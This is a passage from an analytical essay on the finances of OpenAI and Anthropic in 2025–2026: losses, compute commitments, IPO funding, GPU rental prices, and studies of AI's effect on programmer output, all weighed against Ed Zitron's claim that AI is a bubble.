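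The revenue projection was close. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). But Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that its operating loss was more than $8 billion. Staff, sales and any computing beyond the projection must account for the other $6 billion or so of the loss.

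### OpenAI's loss in 2025

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, show that the company lost $20.92 billion on its operations. Its net loss was much larger, at $60.4 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion.

The $39.5 billion difference between the two losses arose outside OpenAI's operations. Most of it was probably a non-cash change in the recorded value of securities, since OpenAI would have had to owe hundreds of billions of dollars to pay that much in interest. The $20.9 billion loss is therefore a much better guide to what investors had to provide, although it isn't an exact measure of cash spent. It includes pay in shares, which uses no cash, and leaves out money spent on equipment that OpenAI will depreciate later.

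Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, mostly for computing. Zitron puts the Azure bill at $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

OpenAI's gross margin is harder to establish. Zitron reported that it spent $3.65 billion on inference at Azure between July and September 2025. Its revenue in that quarter was about $3.5 billion, judging by later reports that sales had almost tripled in a year. On these figures, inference alone cost at least as much as OpenAI's entire revenue.

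However, much of that inference served people who use ChatGPT for free. A lab can treat the cost of free users as marketing, on the grounds that some of them will later subscribe, and report a much higher gross margin on its paying customers. It still has to pay for the computing, so a gross margin that leaves out free users is a poor guide to whether it can afford its bills.

### The latest results

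Both labs grew by almost half between the second and third quarters of 2026, but only OpenAI made large losses. The OpenAI figures below come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which drew on press reports of investor documents. Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing. "Adjusted" results exclude pay in shares and, for Anthropic, some charges for charitable donations.

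| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 18% | almost 50% | 144% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.2 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

OpenAI's margin improved because its revenue grew by a larger percentage than its costs. In dollars, costs still grew more, rising $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose $3.3 billion. Pay in shares added another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the same documents. That brings the loss to about $13.5 billion.

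The two revenue figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, while OpenAI's gives revenue of $80. The profit in dollars is the same, but Anthropic's method makes revenue look larger and the profit margin smaller.

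OpenAI's own revenue estimates also call for some caution. In October it reported a revenue run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

### The dispute over Anthropic's profit

In the spring, Anthropic expected its first operating profit, $559 million for the second quarter, but warned that later quarters might not be profitable, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Zitron wrote in the August essay that people could go around "claiming that Anthropic was profitable (it wasn't)".

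Anthropic's prospectus shows an operating profit of $974 million for that quarter. These interim figures are unaudited but follow ordinary accounting rules and include share-based pay. In the third quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its warning about later quarters was therefore correct.

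Zitron could point instead to Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Most of the charge came from convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares. When investors value Anthropic more highly, the shares it owes to the noteholders are worth more, so it records a larger loss.

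Cash flow matters most for paying bills. Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026 and that it spent $482 million on capital expenditure, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. These figures are hard to reconcile with Zitron's picture of a company that survives by passing investors' money to its suppliers.

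Zitron had also overestimated Anthropic's costs. In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, he assumed that it spent at least $9 billion on computing in the first quarter ($4 billion for inference and $5 billion for training). The prospectus implies an operating loss of $1.7 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion for that quarter, so Anthropic's total costs, including staff, were about $6.4 billion.

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations and to $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. If the same computing would have cost a third less under long contracts, using them would have saved Anthropic about $1.7 billion and given it an operating profit of $1.1 billion.

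Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid extra for computing capacity it didn't need, which suggests that it is short of machines, a better problem than lacking customers. But it will keep paying the short-term rent until its long-term capacity is ready. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's adjusted margin, which counts that rent as an expense, fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of the rent.

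### Profitable models and unprofitable labs

Defenders of the labs often say that each model makes money, and that the company loses money only because it is already training a bigger one. For example, each model might bring in twice its training cost in gross profit the following year and then become obsolete, while its successor costs four times as much to train.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, if training costs stop rising |
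|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit from last year's model | $0 | $2 billion | $8 billion | $32 billion |
| Cost of training the next model | $1 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Result for the company | −$1 billion | −$2 billion | −$8 billion | +$16 billion |

Every model in the table is a good investment, yet the company's loss grows until its training budget levels off. A growing loss therefore doesn't prove that the business is unsound. Microsoft's spending on data centers is similarly hard to judge, because Microsoft also pays this year for revenue that will arrive later.

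Zitron dismisses this defense as a "theoretical" mantra. He objects that nobody has explained how the labs would work without unlimited money, and that even profitable labs would have to grow at an "impossible rate" to meet their commitments. He is right to be impatient with the idea that labs "can just stop training." A lab that stops will soon be selling an inferior product, and its customers can easily switch to a rival. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models were less competitive in practice. He takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

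But the labs don't have to stop training to become profitable. In the table, the company makes $16 billion in year 4 while spending $16 billion on its next model. It only has to slow the growth of its training budget, which is difficult when a competitor keeps increasing its own. Training is best treated as a regular cost of staying in business, and a lab should be able to pay for it out of gross profit.

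Anthropic's revenue more than covered its computing bill in the second quarter, when it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Anthropic describes the $5.6 billion as the cost of compute, which suggests that it includes both training and inference. If so, 52% of revenue was left after paying for both. The margin after inference alone, before other direct costs such as cloud partners' commissions, would have been higher. Two quarters earlier, Anthropic took in only 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing.

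OpenAI failed the test by a wide margin. The defense works only if OpenAI's gross profit eventually grows much faster than its training budget. Its third-quarter results do not yet show this, because its loss was still growing in dollars.

### What the labs have promised to spend

By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Together, these sums are more than 15 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

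Some of the contracts can be cancelled. Tully counted $630 billion in seven computing contracts in the October version of the prospectus and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion, and must pay it whether or not it uses the machines. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, is among the most flexible because it can be ended with 90 days' notice.

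OpenAI's accounts are not public, so its total is less certain. It originally promised Microsoft $250 billion, Oracle about $300 billion and Amazon $138 billion, a total of about $688 billion, not counting smaller suppliers such as CoreWeave. These contracts last for different periods, and OpenAI has already paid part of what it promised Microsoft. Zitron says OpenAI projects spending $750 billion on computing over three and a half years, roughly from mid-2026 to the end of 2029. That is an average of $214 billion a year, compared with the $50 billion it expected to spend in 2026.

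### How fast OpenAI must grow

A simple projection shows how much of the $750 billion OpenAI could pay from its own income:

Funding gap = computing bill − (total revenue × share left after all other costs)

Suppose revenue starts at $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and grows at a steady rate through the end of 2029. Staff, sales and other costs would take 30% of revenue, leaving 70% for computing. Anthropic was close to this in the second quarter, when its non-computing costs took about a third of revenue on the adjusted basis.

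| Yearly growth | Total revenue, July 2026–2029 | Left for computing | Gap for investors to fill | Revenue in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $294 billion | $206 billion | $544 billion | $129 billion |
| 100% | $545 billion | $382 billion | $368 billion | $299 billion |
| 150% | $921 billion | $645 billion | $105 billion | $576 billion |
| 166% | $1,072 billion | $750 billion | None | $691 billion |
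| 200% | $1,448 billion | $1,014 billion | None | $986 billion |

To pay for all its computing from income, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue by about 166% a year, or 28% a quarter, until the end of 2029. It has recently grown about that fast. If its revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the $50 billion run rate it reached in September, its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion, 167% more than in 2025. It grew 18% in the second quarter, which was below the required rate, and grew well above that rate in the third.

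If OpenAI kept up that pace for three more years, its revenue in 2029 would be about $690 billion, close to what all of Amazon takes in now. Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, because it runs out of easy customers. If OpenAI's growth slowed to 150% in 2027, 100% in 2028 and 60% in 2029, its revenue would reach $280 billion a year and leave a gap of about $355 billion. Zitron's own estimate, that OpenAI might have to raise "half a trillion dollars or more", corresponds to revenue growth of about 65% a year.

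The assumption about other costs is generous to OpenAI. Even if computing took $15 billion of its $20.9 billion of adjusted costs in the third quarter, its other costs equaled 59% of revenue. If OpenAI could cut those only to half of revenue, it would need to grow about 205% a year. The projection also adds up the whole period, although the bills come due before most of the revenue arrives. At 166% growth, OpenAI would earn nearly two-thirds of the total in 2029, so it would probably need investors' money before then.

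However, the $750 billion is a plan, and a company whose sales disappoint can train smaller models, delay contracts or negotiate with its suppliers. That would help OpenAI survive, but Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon would earn less from data centers they had already built. Their investors therefore have nearly as much reason to worry about a lab halving its spending as about one that cannot pay.

### Zitron's $100 billion test

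Zitron claims that OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet their commitments even if each had annualized revenue of $100 billion. He is right about OpenAI. If it could spend 70% of that revenue on computing, it would have $70 billion a year, a third of the average annual bill in its plan.

Whether Anthropic can pay depends on when the payments fall due. Spread evenly over 20 years, its $895.4 billion would cost about $45 billion a year, which $100 billion of revenue could easily cover. But it will probably pay a large part much sooner. It has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, and UBS's percentages imply that it will spend $76 billion there in 2027 alone.

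Analysts' forecasts put Anthropic's combined spending at Google and Amazon at about $101 billion in 2027. If its revenue were $100 billion, it would have $70 billion to spend, leaving it $31 billion short. Zitron's claim also holds for Anthropic in 2027 if the forecasts are right.

It is less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic's annualized revenue may pass $100 billion very soon. Revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, and another quarter of 47% growth would bring that to almost exactly $100 billion. To pay the $101 billion from income, Anthropic would need revenue of about $145 billion in 2027, which would require growth of 23% or 24% a quarter, half the rate of its latest quarter. Including the SpaceX contract at its current price raises the required rate to about 28%.

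Anthropic's record makes it plausible but not certain that its revenue will cover its computing bill. Its run rate rose from $1 billion in December 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $47 billion in May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Growth then dropped from 144% to 47% in one quarter. If it fell by the same proportion again, it would be about 15%, and Anthropic's 2027 revenue would be only about $112 billion. The company would then have to use its savings to pay part of the bill.

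### Raising money from investors

Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an undrawn credit line, Nolan reported. On 18 November it sold its first shares to the public at $83 each, above the expected price range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares began trading the next day at $111.50, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

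The proceeds bring September's total to nearly $228 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since. That would cover a gap of $31 billion a year for about seven years. Anthropic could now go several years without new capital, although Zitron told Bloomberg in July that the labs need a constant supply of it.

OpenAI has raised less and spends faster. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a small news site. At the third quarter's adjusted loss, that sum would last a little under three years. But OpenAI plans to spend more, and quadrupling its computing bill would use up the money much sooner unless revenue kept pace.

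OpenAI's obvious next source of money is a stock market listing. The company said in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus and had not settled on a date, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By late October, observers expected it to list in 2027, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*. If OpenAI raised as much as Anthropic did, the money would cover less than a quarter of the $355 billion gap. It would have to sell more shares afterward, as a listed company can.

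A company that raises money by selling shares has to give up more of the business when its share price is lower. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise $100 billion by giving new shareholders about 6% of the business. If its value falls to $500 billion, it has to give them about 17% to raise the same amount. A lab would be most likely to need money after disappointing sales, which is also when its shares would be cheapest. This is the strongest part of Zitron's case, because a lab that depends on investors can run into trouble when they expect its customers to leave, even if none have left yet.

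Debt suits OpenAI less well. Lenders want interest every year, and a company with an operating loss can pay it only with money it gets from someone else. Convertible notes postpone the problem because the lender expects to end up with shares. Under a chip lease like Anthropic's with Google, someone else borrows the money, but the lab must still pay rent for years.

### Pressure on prices

All of these projections assume that the labs can keep charging enough to leave a large margin after inference costs, but prices are already falling. Nolan reported that lower prices on new models and discounts on contracts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. OpenAI made what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts in the same period, and its growth picked up.

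A price cut reduces profit by a much larger percentage than revenue. Suppose a lab sells $100 of model use that costs $40 to run, leaving $60 for training and staff. If it cuts the price by 30%, the same use brings in $70 and leaves only $30. Customers would have to double their use to restore the original $60, and the lab would need twice as many machines. A 15% fall in prices with no extra use would have wiped out Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter.

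Cheap *open-weight* models add to this pressure. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable machines can run the models. Amazon's Ergo and many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Several cloud companies can offer the same model, and none of them has to recover what its developer spent on training, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of the computing alone. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot match that price for long, because their gross profit has to pay for the next model.

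How much business OpenAI and Anthropic lose to cheaper models will depend on how much a better model is worth to the customer. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour, and a task costs 50 cents with a cheap model and $5 with a better one. If the programmer needs 15 minutes to fix the cheap model's mistakes, using it costs about $20 more overall. For sorting customer emails, which both models do equally well, the cheap one is the better choice. The labs can therefore charge high prices only for work that cheaper models still do badly, and they need to keep improving their models as the cheaper ones catch up.

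AI labs can lower their prices without lowering their margins, because new chips and more efficient models also reduce the cost of inference. A lab that halves its cost per task can halve its prices and keep the same percentage margin. But it then earns half as many dollars per task, while its long-term computing contracts still require the payments it agreed to earlier. It would have to sell twice as much work to keep up with those payments.

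The $600 million Anthropic reported covers only its own price cuts and discounts, so it excludes any work that customers moved to a cheaper competitor. Cheap models threaten Amazon less than they threaten the labs it has invested in, because customers who choose Ergo can still rent Amazon's machines to run it.

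## Whether there is demand beyond the two labs

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing to sell AI to customers, who paid them $27 billion between July and September 2026. Zitron's critics therefore say that he treats the two labs as the source of demand and ignores their customers. He replies that many of those customers buy because prices are artificially low or because AI is in fashion. The evidence on present demand is mostly against him. The three cloud companies sell more AI to customers other than the two labs than he estimates, and computing was scarce for much of 2026. It is much less certain that customers will pay enough to recover the cost of the data centers.

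### Two buyers and their customers

Zitron writes in the August essay that if two companies provide 73% of AI revenue, "there is not really that much demand for AI". That doesn't follow, because two buyers can be supplying many customers of their own. A dairy that sells all its milk to two supermarket chains has only two customers, but many thousands of households drink the milk. If one chain went bankrupt, the dairy would be left with some unpaid bills and might have to cut its price for a while, but most of the shoppers would buy their milk somewhere else.

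*AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, an April 2026 critique of Zitron in The Argument, argues mainly from the number of final customers. By then, about 30% of Fortune 500 companies had contracts with a leading AI startup, and more than half of Americans used a chatbot at least weekly. The critique's writer pays $100 a month for Claude and considers it worth comfortably more. Most people use chatbots for free, so the chatbot figure shows interest more than demand, but companies pay for their contracts.

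The comparison with a dairy fails for training, because the labs use much of their computing to train new models that no customer has ordered. In The Information's projections for Anthropic in 2025, training took 60% of the computing bill. If a lab failed, its users would move to a competitor and need roughly as much inference as before, but nobody would have to take over its training. The objection to Zitron therefore applies to only part of the labs' spending. The rest depends on how many companies want to build frontier models and can fund them.

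### Whether low prices create the demand

Zitron explained the subsidy argument in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, a November 2025 podcast with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Zitron, 2025). He said the labs were charging less for their models while the cost of running them was not falling. When the labs had to charge the full cost, costs would rise sharply for startups that build products on their models. He called this a "subprime AI crisis", after the American mortgage borrowers of the 2000s who could not pay once their low introductory rates ended.

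From July to September 2026, the two labs together spent $35.4 billion on the adjusted figures and took in $27 billion, so customers paid 76 cents of every dollar spent and investors subsidized the other 24. OpenAI accounted for all of the shortfall. Even if it lost no customers, it would have had to more than double its prices to break even, while Anthropic's customers already paid more than its adjusted costs. Some of the $27 billion came from startups that lose money themselves, so investors indirectly supplied part of that revenue too.

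Zitron was wrong that price cuts are "just subsidies", because the cost of running models has also fallen. Microsoft told investors in July that its systems could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year. It also cut chip costs for one business product by 89% by switching to its own smaller speech model. These are Microsoft's own figures, and it presumably chose its best examples, but savings even half as large would allow big price cuts.

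The closest thing to a test of the subprime prediction came in June 2026, when Microsoft began charging for GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, according to use. Customers had mainly paid a flat subscription, so the heaviest users could cost Microsoft far more than they paid. The number of business subscriptions kept growing, and chief executive Satya Nadella said Copilot revenue had "accelerated over 60%" from one quarter to the next. Microsoft's margins on the product improved.

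Higher prices could explain much of that revenue, but use grew as well. According to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Nadella said in October that customers' use of credits for GitHub's AI agents had more than doubled. Zitron's theory implies that many customers will leave once they have to pay for what they use. That did not happen at GitHub, at least in the first few months. Microsoft has not disclosed whether the new prices cover the full cost.

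Zitron's remaining explanation, on which he agrees with the writer Nik Suresh in the August essay, is that much of the demand comes from peer pressure and a "near-religious attachment to theoretical productivity benefits". A company that buys AI only to keep up with others should end up with unused licenses. But Microsoft reports that daily users of Copilot rose nearly 50% from April–June to July–September 2026.

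However, staff may use a tool because their managers insist on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shopify tells all its staff it expects them to use AI well, and that Coinbase has fired engineers for not adopting it. Usage figures alone can't distinguish people who want to use AI from people who have been told to. Measuring what users produce is more useful, as two studies of programmers did in 2026.

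### What the clouds sell to other customers

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds AI to Word, Excel and the other Office programs. It is the best-known AI product that a hyperscaler sells directly to businesses, and it had more than 30 million paid seats by July 2026. Wells Fargo estimated its revenue at $3.859 billion for the year to June. Zitron concludes that Microsoft must be giving "massive discounts", since that revenue works out to only about $11 a month per seat.

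That calculation compares a whole year's revenue with the number of seats on the last day of the year. Microsoft added more than twice as many seats in the final quarter as in the one before, so customers had paid for many of them for only a few weeks. If Microsoft averaged 15 million seats over the year, each brought in about $21 a month. If it averaged 10 million, each brought in about $32. Large buyers probably did get discounts, but the figures do not show massive ones.

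Some of those buyers are very large. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff, and HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats. Wells Fargo expects Copilot revenue of $10 billion in the year to June 2027. That would be impressive growth for office software, but it would cover only a small part of the $186 billion that analysts expect Microsoft to spend on capex that year. In October, Microsoft reported growth in Copilot use but, as Millward noted, gave no new total for seats.

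Foundry, Microsoft's service for companies that build on AI models, had 100,000 customers in July, and its revenue had more than doubled in a year, but Microsoft did not give the amount. The number of customers on course to process a trillion tokens a year had quadrupled. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the usual unit for charging.)

Zitron puts the three companies' sales of AI computing to customers other than AI labs at "less than $30 billion". He does not show how he calculated this, and the bank estimates he cites elsewhere in the essay add up to more.

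| AI revenue apart from the labs' own purchases | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, from Vertex, 2026 | $22.5 billion | $28.3 billion |
| Amazon, 2026 | $8.5 billion | $12.6 billion |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $6.6 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Total | $37.6 billion | $51.4 billion |

Microsoft's range depends on whether Wells Fargo counted the share of sales that OpenAI pays Microsoft among OpenAI's purchases. Zitron might exclude Office Copilot because it is software rather than computing, but the total would still be $34 billion to $48 billion.

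He also says that his $30 billion is too high, because it includes sales of Claude and OpenAI's models through Foundry, Bedrock and Vertex. But customers buy those models with their own money, so that spending belongs in any measure of final demand. Vertex also sells Google's own Gemini models, which would be unaffected if either lab failed. Zitron writes that he is not confident of "more than a few billion dollars" of demand outside the labs. For demand to be that low, the labs' models would have to earn around nine-tenths of the revenue in the table, but Office Copilot alone brings in nearly $4 billion.

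The forecasts in his essay are even harder to reconcile with his view of demand. For the 2027 financial years, they include $107 billion of AI revenue from sources other than the labs' purchases, at least twice the total in the table. Microsoft accounts for $18.7 billion of that, and Barclays' percentages imply about $15 billion for Amazon. The other $73 billion or so would have to come from Google, whose Vertex sales would need to grow about two and a half times in a year. Analysts may be too optimistic about Google, but they expect demand outside the labs to grow.

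Zitron's claim that no other customer buys on the labs' scale is better supported. UBS estimates that Meta will spend only about $1 billion at Google Cloud in 2026. Nadella has said that he does not want to depend on a few big buyers. In October he contrasted Microsoft's broad base of business customers with having "four customers who buy a lot of capacity", and added, "that's not a business, as far as I'm concerned." OpenAI alone had provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue that quarter.

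Zitron treats the three clouds as "a representative sample of all AI compute", but their sales don't include the computing that companies such as Meta and Google use for their own products. That demand is large, though Meta's share of it will not fill a data center that Microsoft has built for OpenAI.

### Evidence of a shortage

Microsoft said in July that demand for Azure "continues to exceed available capacity". It had added a gigawatt of capacity in three months, and the part that was ready early sold almost immediately. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that Microsoft executives had told Business Insider they were so short of machines that Copilot got them before Azure's customers did. The shortage continued into the autumn. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion of capex for July to September but spent $45.2 billion, partly because deliveries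 were late, Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*.

The shortage weakens one of Zitron's main arguments. He says that if many other companies wanted AI computing, their spending would appear in the analysts' estimates. But companies can't spend money on machines their suppliers don't have. Sales figures during a shortage show only who got the machines, and the labs had reserved theirs under long contracts. However, a queue can exaggerate demand, because a customer that needs 1,000 chips may order them from three suppliers and later cancel two orders.

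Rents are better evidence of demand than queues, because customers have to pay them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year rental contracts for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) The rent rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although machines normally become cheaper to rent as they age. Providers had no chips of any type left for customers who wanted to rent without a contract.

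Rents for newer chips rose faster. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) reported that rents for Nvidia's B200 went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to an index by the company Ornn. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* covers the longer trend, using the prices that 75 providers advertise for 17 types of chip.

| Chips | Period | Hourly rent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025–March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | +38% |
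| B200 | March–April 2026 | $2.31 to $4.95 | +114% |
| Released 2024 or later, no contract | October 2024–November 2026 | $2.12 to $5.45 | +157% |
| Released 2020–2023, no contract | October 2024–November 2026 | $1.35 to $1.60 | +19% |
| Older chips, no contract | October 2024–November 2026 | $1.77 to $1.06 | −40% |

The 157% rise overstates the change for any single chip because Sarı takes the median of whatever providers list each month, and expensive models such as the B300 joined the newest group after 2024. Short-term movements are also unreliable. In May 2026, Ornn's index for the H100 climbed to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while a competing index from Silicon Data rose gently to $2.64, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous guide. Miller (2026) explains in *Nvidia GPU Rental Market* that Ornn uses actual trade prices, and a few unusual trades can move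 such an index.

Even so, rents on four-year-old chip models would not have risen by more than a third in five months if the industry had too many chips. Zitron's claim that the companies are overbuilding cannot be true of the capacity they had running in 2026, though it could still be true of what they will open in 2027 and 2028.

The rents also don't show who wants the machines. SemiAnalysis lists money raised by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer labs among the causes of the shortage. If investors stopped funding the labs, rents would probably fall for everyone. So high rents are good evidence against an oversupply today, but weaker evidence of demand beyond the labs.

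### How a fully rented chip can lose money

A company that has already bought a chip will rent it out for any price above the cost of running it. Full data centers therefore show only that customers are paying more than the running costs.

Suppose an H100 cost its owner $50,000, including its share of the server, the network and the building, and costs $5,000 a year to run. The owner rents it out every hour of the year and wants a 10% return. The rent the owner needs to charge depends on how many years the chip can be rented out.

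| Years of full use | Hourly rent needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | $2.87 |
| 4 | $2.37 |
| 6 | $1.88 |

At $1.70 an hour, the rent in October 2025, this owner would earn about 5% a year if the chip lasted six years. If it lasted four, the owner would get back less than $40,000 of the $50,000, even with the chip never idle. Renting it out would still be better than leaving it unused, because running it costs only 57 cents an hour.

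At the March 2026 rent of $2.35, the same chip is a good investment over six years and almost reaches the 10% return over four. But a one-year contract guarantees that rent for only one year. If the industry adds the 50 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027, the owners of all those chips will compete for customers. Rent for Sarı's oldest group fell 40% in two years, even though there was a shortage for most of that time.

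A long contract protects a hyperscaler from falling rents for as long as its customer can pay. If the customer fails, the hyperscaler has to find new tenants at the market price, probably when the labs are buying less and rents are falling.

### What programmers produce with AI

Programming is the best place to look for lasting demand, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. One study examined a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

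The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect, because developers who adopted AI early were already more productive.

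The company reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of the rise would have happened without AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically conclusive. The researchers think these methods understate the effect because the company-wide surge of early 2026 is counted as a general trend rather than an effect of AI.

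The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed did not rise. But the increase was 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and only about 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. Many large companies depend on old code. The researchers consider this company an unusually favorable case because it put no limit on what developers could spend on AI.

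The company's monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. Each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

The study shows that programmers produced more code, but it did not measure the code's value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer by tracking the work until it was available to users. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because, by the time of adoption, many apparent non-users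 were probably using AI privately.

The researchers studied three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
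| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

So coding activity rose 180% and releases 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that the two are mostly needed together. If both matter equally at a given stage, the relationship is:

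Output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code raises output by only 26%, because people cannot review and release the code any faster.

The researchers found more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A larger share of apps attracted almost no users. Either the additional apps were poor, or users had not found them yet.

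The result is discouraging for companies that sell AI by the token, because their revenue depends on how much the models write, while customers benefit from the software they release. A manager who sees 17 times as much code but only 30% more releases may conclude that the company could buy far fewer tokens and lose little. But the study leaves out software that businesses write for their own use, which is a large part of programmers' work. The review bottleneck may also be easing, since He and colleagues' company had already moved much of its reviewing to AI, which uses still more computing.

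### How much customers could spend

The median American software engineer earned $130,000 in 2024, according to The Argument, or about $10,800 a month. At $856 a month, the AI tool costs about 8% of that salary, so it pays for itself if it makes the engineer's work at least 8% more valuable. If the additional work were as useful as the rest, a 30% increase in finished software would be more than enough, and so would a 14% increase in pull requests, the lowest estimate in He and colleagues' study.

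The cost per pull request is also low. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, it accounted for about 14 of the 44 pull requests each developer made in April 2026, at $61 each. Before the company set its target, a pull request would have cost about $510 in salary at the American median. The $61 leaves out the time people spend directing the AI and checking its work, but the gap is wide. At these prices, a company has good reason to keep paying, which is evidence against Zitron's claim that the benefits are theoretical.

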